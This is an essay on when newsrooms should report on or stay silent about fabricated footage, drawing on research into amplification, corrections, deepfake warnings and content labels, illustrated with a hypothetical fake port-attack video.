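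We also don't know how many lives suicide-reporting guidelines save. Scotti Requena, Arya and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Media Guidelines on Suicide-Related Reporting Quality and Suicides*, found that the share of stories leaving out the suicide method rose by about a third after guidelines appeared. Only three studies had measured the effect on suicides. Their combined estimate was a 3% fall, with a confidence interval from a 16% fall to an 11% rise. There is good evidence that some coverage does harm, but much less that guidelines prevent it.

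### From silence to strategic amplification

In a 2018 Guardian op-ed, Donovan and boyd argued that editors used to practise strategic silence without knowing it, by choosing what to print. Hot Air's *The case for quarantining extremist ideas* (2018) reproduces the passage, in which they also argue that competition for audiences undid the old norms. In another passage, reproduced in Read Write Respond's *The case for quarantining extremist ideas*, they write that outlets "must opt for silence" if they cannot argue that their reporting serves a just and ethical society.

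When a few editors controlled most of what the public saw, their silence could keep something from the public. Now an editor who leaves out a clip achieves little if a recommendation algorithm is showing it to millions. By the autumn of 2019, according to a guide from the American Press Institute, Donovan and boyd had come to doubt whether editors could still use silence strategically, because the way information spreads had changed. They proposed "strategic amplification" instead, in which news organisations and platforms both take responsibility for what they spread.

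This principle is sensible but vague, and one of boyd's examples is more useful. In 2018 a man drove a van into pedestrians in Toronto and killed ten people, and many reports named the obscure misogynistic subculture he subscribed to. Nieman Reports cites Google data showing that searches for it rose 20-fold in a day. People were bound to be curious about the attack, but they could hardly have searched for a name they had never heard. boyd advises reporting on the hatred that leads to such attacks without repeating the phrases its promoters want to spread.

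A newsroom could treat the port video similarly. If its reporters can establish that ships are loading as usual, it can publish that with a new photograph and not mention the video. This gives people who have seen the fake the information they need without telling other readers about it.

### Phillips's interviews and three tests

The most influential account of how journalists see this problem is *The Oxygen of Amplification* (2018), by the communication scholar Whitney Phillips. She interviewed 50 people with inside knowledge of the news media, mainly about coverage of trolls, conspiracy theories and white nationalists around the 2016 US election.

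Many reporters were torn because they saw dangers in both covering a fake and ignoring it. Coverage can make a small group look large, make its story more believable, expose people to harassment and teach others that the tactic works. But if a careful reporter stays away, a less informed one may cover it first. Readers may also miss a chance to learn how the deception works, and the falsehood may keep spreading anyway.

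Some hoaxers want journalists to investigate. After the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida, users of the message board 4chan planted false claims linking the gunman to white supremacist groups. The Anti-Defamation League, which monitors extremism, published the claim after the leader of one group, who had also been fooled, confirmed it. Other outlets then published it too. A commenter on the social network Gab wrote that it takes only one article before "everyone else picks up the story".

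Phillips recommends three tests of whether such a story is worth reporting:

1. **Tipping point:** has the story spread beyond the community where it began?
2. **Social benefit:** would coverage do some public good, such as opening a new conversation or adding to an existing one?
3. **Potential harm:** could the story hurt someone, or could readers use it to hurt someone?

Laura Norkin, a former senior editor at Refinery29, told Phillips she used a simpler check. She asked whether the story would go away if nobody covered it. If it probably would, and coverage had no other social benefit, she didn't cover it.

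These are good questions, but Phillips doesn't say how to weigh the answers. A fake can easily pass the first two questions and still be dangerous to repeat. The questions are also based on fifty interviews, which can show what pressures journalists feel and which cases they regret, but not how often coverage spreads a fake further or how often a fake fades without coverage.

Phillips advises reporters to treat coordinated attacks as contagious, by analogy with suicide, mass shootings and terrorism. The evidence for contagion is mixed even for shootings. Nieman Reports describes a 2015 study that found copycat attacks soon after high-profile killings, and a later study that found no short-term effect but possible imitation over longer periods. For hoaxes, the claim is based on the analogy and on manipulators' own boasts.

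### Finding the tipping point

First Draft, an organisation that trained journalists to deal with misinformation, turned the first of Phillips's tests into practical advice. In *Responsible Reporting in an Age of Information Disorder*, Kwan (2019) warns that reporting too early can spread a falsehood beyond a niche community, while waiting too long lets it get out of control. The tipping point lies between the two, and a falsehood may have reached it when it jumps from one platform to another, such as from 4chan to Twitter, or starts spreading fast on a single platform.

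Kwan doesn't give a threshold, because it depends on the country and the case. A newsroom also has to consider whether its own audience has probably seen the falsehood. Some simple algebra shows why that matters so much. Suppose a newsroom publishes a correction of a clip it knows to be fake. Let *s* be the share of the correction's readers who have already seen the clip, *g* the average benefit to each of them, and *h* the average harm to each reader who first learns of the clip from the correction. The correction does more good than harm when

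*sg* > (1 − *s*)*h*, which is the same as *s* > *h* / (*g* + *h*).

If the harm to a new reader is as large as the benefit to someone who had seen the clip, at least half the readers must have seen it already. If the harm is only a ninth as large, 10% is enough. If a clear correction does new readers no harm, there is no minimum share. The case for silence therefore depends heavily on *h*, which experiments on repeated falsehoods and corrections can help estimate.

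Two newsrooms can use the same formula and reasonably disagree. A regional paper near the port may find that half its readers have seen the video, while a national broadcaster may find that hardly any of its viewers have.

The formula leaves out future spread. A clip that a hundred people had seen an hour ago and ten thousand have seen now may reach millions by evening, and a correction published today could reach some of them before the clip does. Kwan therefore advises newsrooms to consider how far manipulated content is likely to spread, as well as how far it has already spread.

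### The port video at 200 views and at 2 million

The port video fails the first test because it has only 200 views, on one anonymous account. If a national site's correction reached a million people, at most 0.02% of them could have seen the original. Publishing would make sense only if the harm to each new reader were less than about one five-thousandth of the benefit to each person corrected. The social benefit is small too, unless the clip shows something new about how forgers work. The newsroom should save the file, keep watching the account and publish nothing about the video.

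But if those 200 viewers are the port's night shift, and they are telling their families to flee, a local reporter has good reason to respond at once. Kwan similarly asks whether the number of viewers matters more than who they are.

At 2 million views, the video has probably passed the tipping point. In a country of 20 million adults, that would be 10% of the adult population if each view came from a different adult living there, but some people will have watched twice and many may live abroad. Still, by this stage relatives of port workers are likely to be calling, and politicians may already be blaming someone for the attack. A correction would now do much more good, and most of the harm from exposure has already happened. The third test then mostly affects what the story contains. For example, details about which tanks are still intact might help someone plan a real attack on the port.

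The Washington Post faced a similar choice in May 2019 over a video of Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives. Someone had slowed it down to make her seem drunk, and it had more than a million views before the Post reported on it. The American Press Institute lists several other reasons for covering it. Pelosi was one of the country's most powerful politicians, the Post was already covering manipulated video, and Facebook had refused to remove the clip, although YouTube had taken it down. Facebook's refusal meant the Post could report on the platforms as well as correct the record.

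All this assumes the newsroom knows the video is fake. If it is still unverified, a low view count is a poor reason to drop it. A genuine recording of an attack also starts with no views, and a reporter who finds it at 200 views may be the first person able to confirm what happened. A newsroom can use the tipping point to help decide whether to publish a correction, but should not use it to decide whether to investigate.

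If the video reaches 2 million views and the checks remain inconclusive, complete silence is hard to defend. The newsroom can report what it knows about the port and say it could not confirm the footage.

### Is a fake like a suicide report?

A suicide report can do harm even when it is accurate and readers understand it. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues suggest that vulnerable people may identify with the person who died, come to see suicide as an acceptable response to difficulties, or learn of a method. A fake does most of its damage by making people believe something false. A journalist can challenge that belief in the same article that mentions the fake, but can't take back a description of a suicide method in the same way.

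Silence about a fake can also leave people believing something untrue, whereas silence about a suicide does not. If a newspaper ignores a fake video of an attack that 2 million people have watched, some of them will go on believing the attack happened.

Coverage of a fake also risks inspiring other forgers. If a fabricated port fire leads the evening news, someone may well try a fabricated airport fire next. Claire Wardle, who co-founded First Draft, says in Kwan's guide that hoaxers count even a debunking as a success, because "It all amounts to coverage." That is plausible, especially for people who want attention. It seems less likely to apply to a government that wants the public to believe in a particular attack, or to a fraudster who needs the fake to last until the market closes, because exposure could ruin their plans. Researchers can compare suicide figures before and after a news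 report, but nobody keeps a comparable register of attempted fakes.

The comparison with suicide reporting is most useful for deciding what to leave out. Just as a reporter can cover a suicide without describing the method, they can cover a fake without explaining how to make one or replaying its most dramatic part.

### Can someone fake the tipping point?

Kwan cites the New York Magazine writer Brian Feldman, who called trending lists "eminently gameable". Teenagers manipulate them to promote pop singers, and conspiracy theorists do too, as when hashtags about Jeffrey Epstein's death dominated Twitter's American trends in August 2019. Getting a video onto several platforms is even easier, since one person can upload the port video to five of them in a few minutes.

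An editor who relies on these signs can therefore be tricked into covering a fake that hardly anyone has seen. Kwan leaves open whether a manipulated trend makes a correction more or less urgent. The correction is probably less urgent at first, because the real audience is smaller than it looks. But a trending list also shows the fake to real people, so a fake that only seemed to have reached the tipping point can soon reach it.

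Reporters can look for evidence that is harder to fake than a view count. They can check whether people with long-established local accounts are discussing the video, whether the port authority is getting calls, and whether their own readers are asking about it. Phillips recommends estimating how many people are taking part in an online campaign and telling readers why the estimate is credible. If only a handful are taking part, the newsroom should reconsider whether to cover the campaign.

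Public view counts can understate how far a fake has spread. A video may have 200 views on the account where a reporter found it while thousands of people share the file in private messages. Questions from readers may be the only sign of this private sharing.

### What if everyone else publishes?

A newsroom achieves little by staying silent if its rivals run the video. This is a collective action problem because each outlet that holds back loses some of its audience, but the public benefits only if most outlets hold back. Under Norkin's check, a newsroom therefore considers what would happen if nobody else covered the story either.

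Newsrooms have sometimes withheld information collectively. When the Taliban kidnapped the New York Times correspondent David Rohde, the paper led a media blackout that lasted until he escaped. Nieman Reports also cites a study of 6,337 stories about the 2019 mosque shootings in Christchurch, New Zealand, which found that only 14% of US publications named the gunman. Such restraint is easier when few outlets have the information or when they can report the event and withhold one detail. It is much harder when a fake is already public and anonymous accounts can earn money by reposting it.

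The Pentagon hoax is a discouraging example. Credible American outlets held back, but broadcasters abroad ran the claim, and the market moved before most newsrooms could have published a correction. In those minutes, people needed a reliable statement that nothing had exploded, and it had to come from the authorities in Arlington.

The strongest practical objection to silence during breaking news is that the people most willing to speak in the first hours are often the least careful, and their version may be all that a worried person can find. Wardle has urged newsrooms to cooperate on corrections as well as restraint. In the journalism.co.uk article *The current threat online is not false content but misleading posts*, Wardle calls on them to "amplify collectively" so that their debunks carry more weight.

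Some people also object to silence on principle. Erik Wemple, then the Washington Post's media critic, told Nieman Reports that withholding a prominent person's false statement can conflict with the public's right to know. The filmmaker Errol Morris asked who would have the authority to decide. Both were talking mainly about political speech and the identities of killers, where the withheld material is real. Their objection is weaker for an anonymous fabrication with 200 views, but it applies fully if a president shares the port video, because the president's decision to share it is news whatever the video shows.

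### Two days before a vote

Silence can do far more harm when an election is close. Two days before Slovakia's parliamentary election of September 30, 2023, an audio recording spread on Facebook. In it, voices that sounded like Michal Šimečka, leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, and the journalist Monika Tódová discussed rigging the election, partly by buying votes from the Roma minority. Šimečka and Tódová both said the recording was fake, and fact-checkers at the news agency AFP found signs of AI manipulation.

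The recording appeared during the 48 hours before the vote, when Slovak media and politicians were supposed to refrain from campaigning and election coverage. That made it harder to rebut widely. Progressive Slovakia came second to Robert Fico's party, Smer, but nobody has shown that the recording changed the result. The law required the media to hold back, so the episode is limited evidence about what happens when newsrooms choose to stay silent.

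The advice to wait for a tipping point has a weakness just before an election. An editor who waits too long can normally publish a correction the next day, but a correction the day after an election can't change anyone's vote. Publishing early is also risky, because it would bring a damaging accusation to voters who hadn't heard it, just before they vote. For a recording already circulating widely, a short report with the denials and the experts' findings, but without the audio, seems better than silence or replaying it. Election reporters could agree on this approach and find out what the law allows in advance, since they won't have time in the last two days before the vote.

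### How much do people learn about fakes from the news?

The case for silence would be much stronger if most people encountered fakes through news coverage. If they mostly encounter them in social media feeds, a newsroom prevents less exposure by holding back. Several studies are relevant, but none of them directly measures where people encounter fakes.

Phillips cites the best experiment on the power of coverage, by Gary King, Benjamin Schneer and Ariel White (2017). They had groups of mostly small American outlets publish stories on agreed policy subjects at randomly chosen times. Over the following week, the extra Twitter discussion of each subject equaled about 63% of a normal day's volume. That is an increase of about 9% across the week, although Phillips describes it as a 63% increase in public conversation. It is still a lot for a few small outlets, and the random timing makes it good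 evidence that coverage gets people talking. But the stories were ordinary journalism, so the experiment doesn't show how many of those people would have missed a fake without the coverage.

Phillips also describes an analysis of links and coverage during the 2016 election by researchers including a team at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center. It found that far-right sites influenced the national agenda but needed larger outlets, such as the New York Times and CNN, to bring their subjects to a national audience. The progressive group Media Matters found that 65% of news organisations' tweets about Donald Trump's false claims repeated them without a rebuttal. This figure doesn't measure how many people learned of the claims from those tweets, since some readers will already have seen the claim on Trump's own account and others will never have seen the outlet's tweet.

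The most direct argument for silence comes from a literature review, *Causes and Consequences of Mainstream Media Dissemination of Fake News* (2020), by Yariv Tsfati and colleagues. Few people visit the websites that publish fake news, yet many know about the most famous false stories, so the review suggests that most people may hear about them from mainstream outlets. This inference is reasonable for famous stories, though friends and social media posts could also explain part of that awareness. It is weak evidence about the many fakes that never become famous.

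To measure properly what share of people first encounter a fake through news coverage, researchers would have to follow the same people across television, news sites, social media and private messages, and record where each of them first saw it. The share may also be different for AI-made video than it was for fakes in 2016, because a fabricated clip can reach millions of people through a recommendation feed before any journalist mentions it.

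## Do corrections and warning labels undo the effect of a fake?

Experiments have found that written corrections rarely lead people to believe a falsehood they had not heard before. However, many people who watch a deepfake after a clear warning that it is fake still judge the person in it partly by what it shows.

Both results affect the tipping-point formula. If corrections mislead new readers, *h* is large and newsrooms have a strong reason to stay silent. If a fake still influences people after a correction, *g* is smaller than editors might hope.

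### Why a repeated claim feels true

People tend to rate a claim as more likely to be true if they have come across it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?* (Ecker, Lewandowsky and Chadwick, 2020) describes two possible reasons. A familiar statement is easier to process, and people may mistake that ease for a sign of truth. They may also assume that many others believe a claim they keep hearing.

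It is hard to correct a false claim without repeating it. "The port was not attacked" still mentions an attack on the port. A repeated claim automatically feels familiar, and that feeling lasts, whereas remembering where the claim came from and whether it was true takes more effort and fades faster. A week later, a reader might vaguely remember a burning port but not remember reading that the video was fake.

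Psychologists call it a familiarity backfire effect when a correction leaves people believing a falsehood more than they would have without it. Much of the fear of this effect comes from one unpublished study of a flyer listing myths and facts about the flu vaccine. Half an hour after reading the flyer, people misremembered a substantial share of the myths as facts, and they viewed the vaccine less favorably than people who had not seen it. Researchers later advised journalists and teachers to repeat falsehoods as little as possible.

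### Correcting claims that people had never heard

Ecker and colleagues tested the case that should worry a newsroom most, in which people first learn of a claim from its correction. They had 91 people rate 48 claims for familiarity, then chose six false and six true ones that hardly anyone knew, such as the true claim that Scotland's national animal is the unicorn.

Some participants saw only the claims, some saw only fact-checks, some saw both, and a control group saw neither. Each fact-check repeated the claim and added only "TRUE" with a green tick or "FALSE" with a red cross. The researchers deliberately left out any explanation because a bare tag is easy to forget, so a backfire effect would be most likely to appear. A week later, participants answered questions that touched on each claim without restating it. The table gives their average scores for the false claims, from 0 to 10,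 with higher scores meaning their reasoning was more in line with the falsehood.

| | Saw neither | Saw only the correction | Saw only the claim | Saw the claim, then the correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 (371 people) | 5.06 | 5.40 | 5.31 | 5.04 |
| Experiment 2 (939 people) | 5.01 | 4.99 | 5.51 | 4.98 |
| Experiment 3 (408 people), easy memory task | 5.11 | 4.74 | – | – |
| Experiment 3, hard memory task | 5.11 | 5.08 | – | – |

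In Experiment 1, people who saw only the correction scored 0.34 higher than people who saw nothing, a small backfire effect. But when asked directly how much they believed each false claim, the two groups were almost identical, at 4.39 and 4.38. The effect did not appear in the larger second experiment. In the third, participants had to memorise dot patterns while reading the fact-checks, to make the corrections harder to absorb. The correction did not backfire even with the harder patterns, and it reduced false beliefs with the easy ones. Across the three experiments, the averages were 5.01 for the correction alone and 5.06 for no exposure.

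The repeat experiments changed the result of the tipping-point formula. In Experiment 1, *h* is 0.34 and *g*, the difference between seeing the claim alone and seeing it with a correction, is 0.27, so about 56% of a newsroom's readers would need to have seen the falsehood already to justify a correction. An editor who had read only that experiment would have had a reasonable case for not publishing one. In Experiment 2, *g* is 0.53 and *h* is slightly below zero, so there is no minimum share of readers who must have seen the falsehood.

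The second experiment also shows that the effect of a bare "FALSE" wears off within a week. Among participants tested a minute after reading, those who had seen only the corrections scored 3.65, far below the 5.01 of people who had seen nothing. Among those tested after a week, the score was 4.99, so by then the correction neither helped nor harmed new readers.

Autry and Duarte had reported that corrections of unexpected details, such as "the car was not blue" when nobody had mentioned a blue car, could make people believe the detail. In *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections*, Prike, Blackley and colleagues (2023) tried to reproduce this using longer news stories and corrections that mattered to the story. In one invented report, a Tokyo football club leaves out its star player, and the chairman says a failed drug test was not the reason. Some readers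 had already seen the drug-test claim and others had not.

In the first experiment, 276 people answered in their own words. Those who had seen only the denial were not significantly more likely to mention drugs than those who had seen neither the false explanation nor the denial. In the second, 604 people used rating scales. Seeing only the denial reduced reliance on the false explanation immediately after reading. A week later, it made no difference in either direction, and the data favoured "no effect" over "some effect" by about twelve to one.

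Ecker, Sharkey and Swire-Thompson (2023), in *Correcting vaccine misinformation*, reran one of the best-known studies to report a backfire effect, with 380 people instead of the original 120. They added a condition that listed ten vaccine myths, labelled them as myths and gave no facts. No condition made people more mistaken about vaccines, either immediately or seven days later.

### When readers distrust the correction

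The exception came in the third experiment by Prike and colleagues, again with 276 people. They compared two stories whose corrections readers found fairly believable with two whose corrections readers tended to doubt. In one of the doubted corrections, a city spokesperson denied that the cost of a new stadium had caused a budget deficit.

When participants answered in their own words, the doubtful denials backfired. One wrote that officials said it wasn't the arena, "so it is probably due to the sports arena". On the rating scales, though, the same denials had no significant effect. Almost nobody who hasn't read the denial will mention an arena, so mentions in the written answers can hardly do anything but increase, which makes a false finding of backfire more likely. The doubtful and believable corrections also belonged to different stories, so some other difference between the stories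 could explain the result.

The result still matters for the port video, because a port authority in wartime might deny an attack whether or not it had happened. Reporting only its denial could persuade some readers that the attack happened, which may be a sensible inference. An independent photograph of ships loading that afternoon doesn't depend on the authority's word.

A correction may also work better if it names the falsehood. Ecker and colleagues (2020) cite an experiment on flu-vaccine myths in which a correction that gave only the facts did worse than versions that repeated the myths, and another in which repeating a falsehood while correcting it made the correction more effective. This is probably because readers have to connect the correction to the falsehood before they can replace one with the other. A newsroom that publishes a photograph of the working port without mentioning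 the video may therefore help fewer of the people who saw the fake. This matters little if the video has 200 views, but much more if it has 2 million.

All these studies used written claims, most of which participants had little reason to care about. The studies also measured only belief. A correction can still give a forger publicity or bring harassment on someone, so *h* may be well above zero for a particular fake even if nobody ends up believing it.

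### Does a deepfake still work after a warning?

People often keep using information in their reasoning after learning that it is false, which is called continued influence. One explanation is that they remember the falsehood and forget the correction. Another is that a correction can leave part of the story unexplained. If a witness names the driver in a hit-and-run and then turns out to be lying, the discredited name is still the only one available.

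Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, tested whether this happens with video. In their first two experiments, participants watched what looked like secret footage of a fictional local official, John Carter, admitting in a bar to taking a bribe. The researchers had filmed an actor and swapped in another man's face. A control group watched the unaltered recording with slot machine noise covering the incriminating words.

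Before watching, some participants read that the video "has been identified and flagged as a deepfake video". Participants then rated whether Carter was guilty of a crime, from −3 for "definitely not" to +3 for "definitely yes", with 0 meaning "impossible to say". In the first experiment, with 175 people, the average rating was 0.87 after the deepfake with a warning and −0.40 after the control video.

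The second experiment had 275 participants and added a general warning that deepfakes exist, with no reference to this video. It also included the genuine recording of the confession, so some participants saw a real video with a false warning.

| Average belief in Carter's guilt | No warning | General warning | Specific warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake | 2.14 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Genuine recording | 2.18 | 1.49 | 1.29 |

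The control video scored −0.29, so the deepfake raised belief in Carter's guilt by 2.43 points when shown without a warning. The specific warning removed 1.52 of those points, a little under two-thirds. That fraction is a rough estimate because each group had only 34 to 48 people.

The general warning worked almost as well against the deepfake, but it also lowered belief in the genuine confession. It made people no more likely to think that the deepfake was fake, and seems to have made them trust video less in general. Clark and Lewandowsky advise against using general warnings at all.

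Disbelief in the warning doesn't fully explain why the deepfake still influenced people who had been warned. In the first experiment, 52 of the 75 people who saw the deepfake with a warning said afterwards that they thought it was fake. More than half of those 52 still called Carter guilty and cited the video's content as a reason. In the second experiment, the figure was 45% among those who had seen either warning and thought the video was fake, compared with 10% in the control group.

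A third experiment, with 223 people, replaced the bribe scenario with an entirely AI-generated video in which a vegan influencer appeared to confess to eating a burger. Belief that she had eaten it averaged 1.04 after the deepfake with a warning and 2.00 after the genuine recording without one. This experiment had no control video.

The main weakness, which the researchers acknowledge, is the fictional setting. John Carter doesn't exist, and some participants may have treated his confession as part of a story they were supposed to accept. No participant's written explanation suggested this confusion, but people don't always notice their own assumptions. Viewers may also have other evidence about a real official, such as a long public record, while participants had none about Carter.

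### Adding doubts about the speaker

Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, including Clark and Lewandowsky, published two larger experiments in August 2026 in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*. They recruited 1,250 people in Britain for each. Participants read about a fictional hit-and-run. Most then watched a deepfake of a woman on a podcast saying she had seen the driver and that he was Christian Whittaker, a local politician. The warning said that the video had been flagged as a deepfake and that its content was therefore likely to be false.

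In the first experiment, the warning reduced belief in Whittaker's guilt, but people who had seen it still scored higher than a control group that had only read about the crash. The scoring exaggerates the difference a little, because half of each score came from written answers. Someone who wrote that a politician had been accused but nobody could confirm it scored higher than someone who didn't mention him, even though the first answer is a fair summary of the evidence and doesn't suggest that the person was fooled. But the second experiment used only rating scales and showed the same pattern.

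The researchers also wanted to know whether a warning works better when the speaker seems less credible. They gave the woman either a British or an Indian accent, because earlier studies had found that listeners trust foreign accents less. But participants found the Indian-accented version more reliable and were more inclined to think Whittaker guilty. A tentative explanation is that they were better at hearing the flaws in a synthetic voice when its accent was familiar.

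In the second experiment, a voiceover introduced the woman either as a respected local doctor or as a publicity-seeking socialite with fraud convictions. Discrediting her lowered belief in the accusation, but the warning made less difference when she already seemed untrustworthy. The warning and the bad reputation together removed only about half of the deepfake's effect.

Newsrooms shouldn't copy this approach even where it helps. If the woman in a deepfake is a real person, she never made the accusation, and attacking her character would harm someone the forger has already wronged. Spearing and colleagues make the same point and describe their study as a test of how warnings work rather than as guidance to follow.

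Labels on real posts may well be less effective than the warnings in these experiments. Participants saw the warning on its own for at least five seconds, while a label on a social media post is easy to scroll past. They also answered right after watching and were not tested again a week later, by which time a bare correction of a written claim had lost most of its effect.

### What "AI-generated" leaves out

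Many platforms label content only as AI-made, which is a weaker claim than calling it false. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), participants read arguments about four policy proposals. Nearly 95% of those who saw a label naming the author as an AI or a human believed it, but the label had no significant effect on how much the argument changed their minds. That is reasonable, since an argument can be good whoever wrote it, but a video of a burning port is useful as evidence only if it is a real recording.

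To test labels on images, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, showed 1,354 people in the United States and the European Union 24 posts that combined true or false claims with AI-made or human-made pictures. Labels slightly helped people reject false claims illustrated with AI images, raising the share correctly rejected from 82.1% to 84.9%. But labels also made people less willing to believe true claims illustrated with labelled AI images, and more willing to believe false claims illustrated with ordinary photographs. Overall, people who saw labels were slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones than people who saw none.

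The extra trust in ordinary photographs is a particular problem for news, because so much false footage is old video with a new caption. Even a perfect system of AI labels would leave that video unlabelled, and some viewers would take the missing label as a sign that the footage is real.

Labels that warn people they could be misled may work better than labels that say how the content was made. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) summarises research in which both kinds reduced belief in misleading posts, but a label about AI origin alone did little to change whether people intended to engage with those posts.

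### What labels do to everything else

*The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook, Bear and colleagues, 2020) explains why a warning on one story can make an unmarked one seem more believable. If fact-checkers are marking false stories, an unmarked story might have been checked and found to be true, or it might not have been checked yet, and readers can't tell which.

In their first study, 5,271 Americans saw a mixture of true and false headlines. For some participants, half of the false headlines carried a tag saying that fact-checkers disputed them. On a scale from 0 to 1, the tag lowered the perceived accuracy of tagged headlines by about 0.03 and raised that of untagged headlines by about 0.01. Both effects were tiny, perhaps because the tag was easy to miss.

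The second study, with 1,568 people, used a large red "FALSE" stamp on three-quarters of the false headlines and asked whether people would consider sharing each one:

- With no stamps anywhere, they would consider sharing 29.8% of the false headlines.
- With the stamps, this fell to 16.1% for the false headlines that had one and rose to 36.2% for the false headlines that didn't.
- When three-quarters of the true headlines also carried a "TRUE" stamp, the extra willingness to share unstamped ones disappeared.

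The participants reasonably inferred that a headline without a stamp was more likely to be true. Of the 20 unstamped headlines, 16 were true, compared with half of all the headlines. But the same inference also makes the fakes that the fact-checkers missed more believable.

The stamps did more good than harm overall. Averaged over stamped and unstamped false headlines, willingness to share fell from 29.8% to about 21%. If the effects stayed the same size, fact-checkers would have to catch fewer than about a third of false headlines before labelling increased the sharing of false headlines overall. Real fact-checkers may well catch fewer than that, but readers who know how little gets checked would probably also be less likely to take a missing label as a sign that a headline is true.

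Warnings can also reduce belief in things that are true. In *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024) ran three survey experiments with 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong to test fact-checks, media literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation. They found that all three interventions reduced belief in false information but also made factual information less credible.

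Whether the drop in belief in false stories is worth the drop in belief in true ones depends on how much of what people see is false. Suppose, for illustration, that a campaign makes people 10 percentage points less likely to believe a false story and 2 points less likely to believe a true one. Someone who reads 100 stories, 5 of them false, will on average believe 0.5 fewer false stories and 1.9 fewer true ones. In its account of the research, the University of Zurich makes the same point about many Western democracies, where reliable news is still much more common than misinformation.

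This loss of trust seems to contradict the implied truth effect, in which warnings made other items more believable. The reason may be that readers who see labels on only some headlines can take a missing label as a sign that a headline is true, while readers of an article about misinformation learn only that the next story could be false. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, and both effects could easily occur in the same person.

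### Describing a fake or replaying it

None of these experiments compared a written description of a fake with the same fake replayed under a label. The written corrections did new readers no lasting harm, and the labelled deepfakes kept a third or more of their effect, but the written claims were mostly trivia, while the videos accused someone of wrongdoing. An accusation might have just as lasting an effect in print. To separate the effect of the format from that of the content, researchers would need to give one group a written debunking of the Carter confession, show another group the labelled video, and test both again a week later.

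Until someone does, describing a fake is safer than showing it. A newsroom can identify the port video in a sentence, say that it is fake, and report what is happening at the port. That gives readers what they need to drop the false belief. Replaying the video adds the one element that kept influencing people who knew it was fake, with no clear benefit to new viewers. It also creates another copy that others can clip and repost without the label.

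The risk of replaying a fake probably depends on what it shows. If it shows a fire at the port that never happened, the correction leaves nothing to explain. But if the fire was real and the fake shows a named worker confessing to starting it, the correction leaves the fire unexplained, and people may go on suspecting the worker. The correction should therefore give the real cause if it is known. If it isn't, the newsroom has an especially strong reason not to replay the confession.

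## How should a newsroom word and show footage it cannot confirm?

A newsroom reporting on unconfirmed footage should tell readers what it checked, what it found and what it still doesn't know. Stock phrases such as "could not be independently verified" leave most of that out. Whether to play the footage is a separate decision, because a newsroom can report on a video without showing it.

### What the agencies and the BBC allow

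The Associated Press (AP) has the strictest published rule. Barrett, in *Standards around generative AI*, tells AP journalists not to use material if they have "any doubt at all" about its authenticity. AP won't send out AI-generated images that it suspects or knows to be false depictions of reality. It makes an exception when an AI illustration or artwork is the subject of a story and the caption clearly labels it. The South China Morning Post reports a similar exception for video and audio. Germany's main news agency, dpa (2026), also lets its staff distribute other people's AI fakes with a disclaimer when the fakes are the news.

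Taken literally, "any doubt at all" would exclude most footage from strangers, because careful analysts can often conclude only that it is "probably genuine". At Reuters, which is also very selective, a team sorts through hundreds of photos and videos a day and might publish a dozen (Reuters, 2026).

The BBC has been more willing to show footage while admitting doubts about it. iMediaEthics' *BBC to Flag User-Generated Content it can't 'Fully Authenticate'* quotes an on-air caution that the BBC had not fully authenticated a clip but that "based on additional checks made on it, it is believed to be genuine". This is better than most disclaimers because viewers learn whether the evidence suggests the clip is genuine, though not what the checks were.

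The organisations also differ in what they require journalists to tell the audience. In its staff handbook, *Standards & Values*, Reuters asks journalists to be explicit about what they don't know and to name the source of outside footage, for example by writing "U.S. Army Photo" rather than "handout". The BBC promises to label any AI output that people could mistake for real, according to an interview published by the EBU (2025), but that promise concerns its own use of AI. The French agency AFP bans photos and videos that someone has staged, manipulated or edited to mislead, according to The Conversation. That ban is little help with the port video while nobody knows whether it was manipulated.

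People make the final decision at all these organisations. Reuters runs several AI detectors on each image but leaves the judgement to its journalists, and a senior editor usually has to approve graphic material. At AFP, a digital verification editor-in-chief and two deputies supervise the fact-checking network. The BBC has appointed "AI representatives" in its teams to advise on individual cases, according to Broadcast's *The BBC has set out new rules for applying AI to shows*. At dpa, staff may use AI tools to find leads but not to make the final check of facts.

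### What the usual phrases commit a publisher to

In May 2012 the BBC's website published a photograph of rows of shrouded bodies as an image of a massacre in the Syrian town of Houla. The caption correctly warned that the BBC could not independently verify the picture, but readers were still shown the wrong event, because the photographer Marco di Lauro had taken it in Iraq in 2003. Hermida (2013) quotes the BBC's social media editor, Chris Hamilton, who said staff had tried to find the original source and had some information suggesting the picture was genuine. Hamilton conceded that both the checks and the decision to publish should have been better.

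Each of the common phrases makes a different promise:

- **"Reportedly"** commits the publisher only to the existence of some report. If the only source is an anonymous account, "an anonymous account posted" is more informative.
- **"Appears to show"** describes what is on the screen and suggests that the footage is probably what it seems. Readers can't tell whether the doubt is about a blurry picture or a possible forgery.
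- **"Purports to show"** commits the publisher only to saying that someone presents the footage this way. It sounds more sceptical than "appears to show", so an editor who swaps one for the other to avoid repetition has changed the meaning.
- **"Could not independently verify"** implies that the newsroom tried. It doesn't tell readers how hard, or what the attempt turned up. A newsroom that hasn't tried should write "has not verified".
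- **"Believed to be genuine"** reports a judgement but leaves out whose it is.

Qualifiers such as "reportedly" offer poor protection under English libel law when a clip seems to show a named person confessing to a crime. A publisher that repeats someone else's allegation is generally as liable as if it had made the allegation itself.

Two sentences would show readers what is in doubt about the port video more clearly than any of these phrases: "The cranes and storage tanks match satellite images of the port. We have not reached the person who filmed the video and do not know when they filmed it."

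### How news sites covered rumours in 2014

In *Lies, Damn Lies, and Viral Content* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2015), Craig Silverman, a journalist who specialises in online misinformation, studied how news sites use this kind of language. Between August and November 2014, he and a research assistant collected 1,660 articles about 113 rumours, ranging from a plan to split Hewlett-Packard to a Florida woman's claim that she had had a third breast implanted. For each article, they recorded separately whether the headline and the body stated the rumour as true, stated it as false, or repeated it with a hedge.

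Silverman then counted the hedges in 655 headlines that had passed on a rumour without endorsing or denying it:

| Hedge | Share of headlines |
|---|---|
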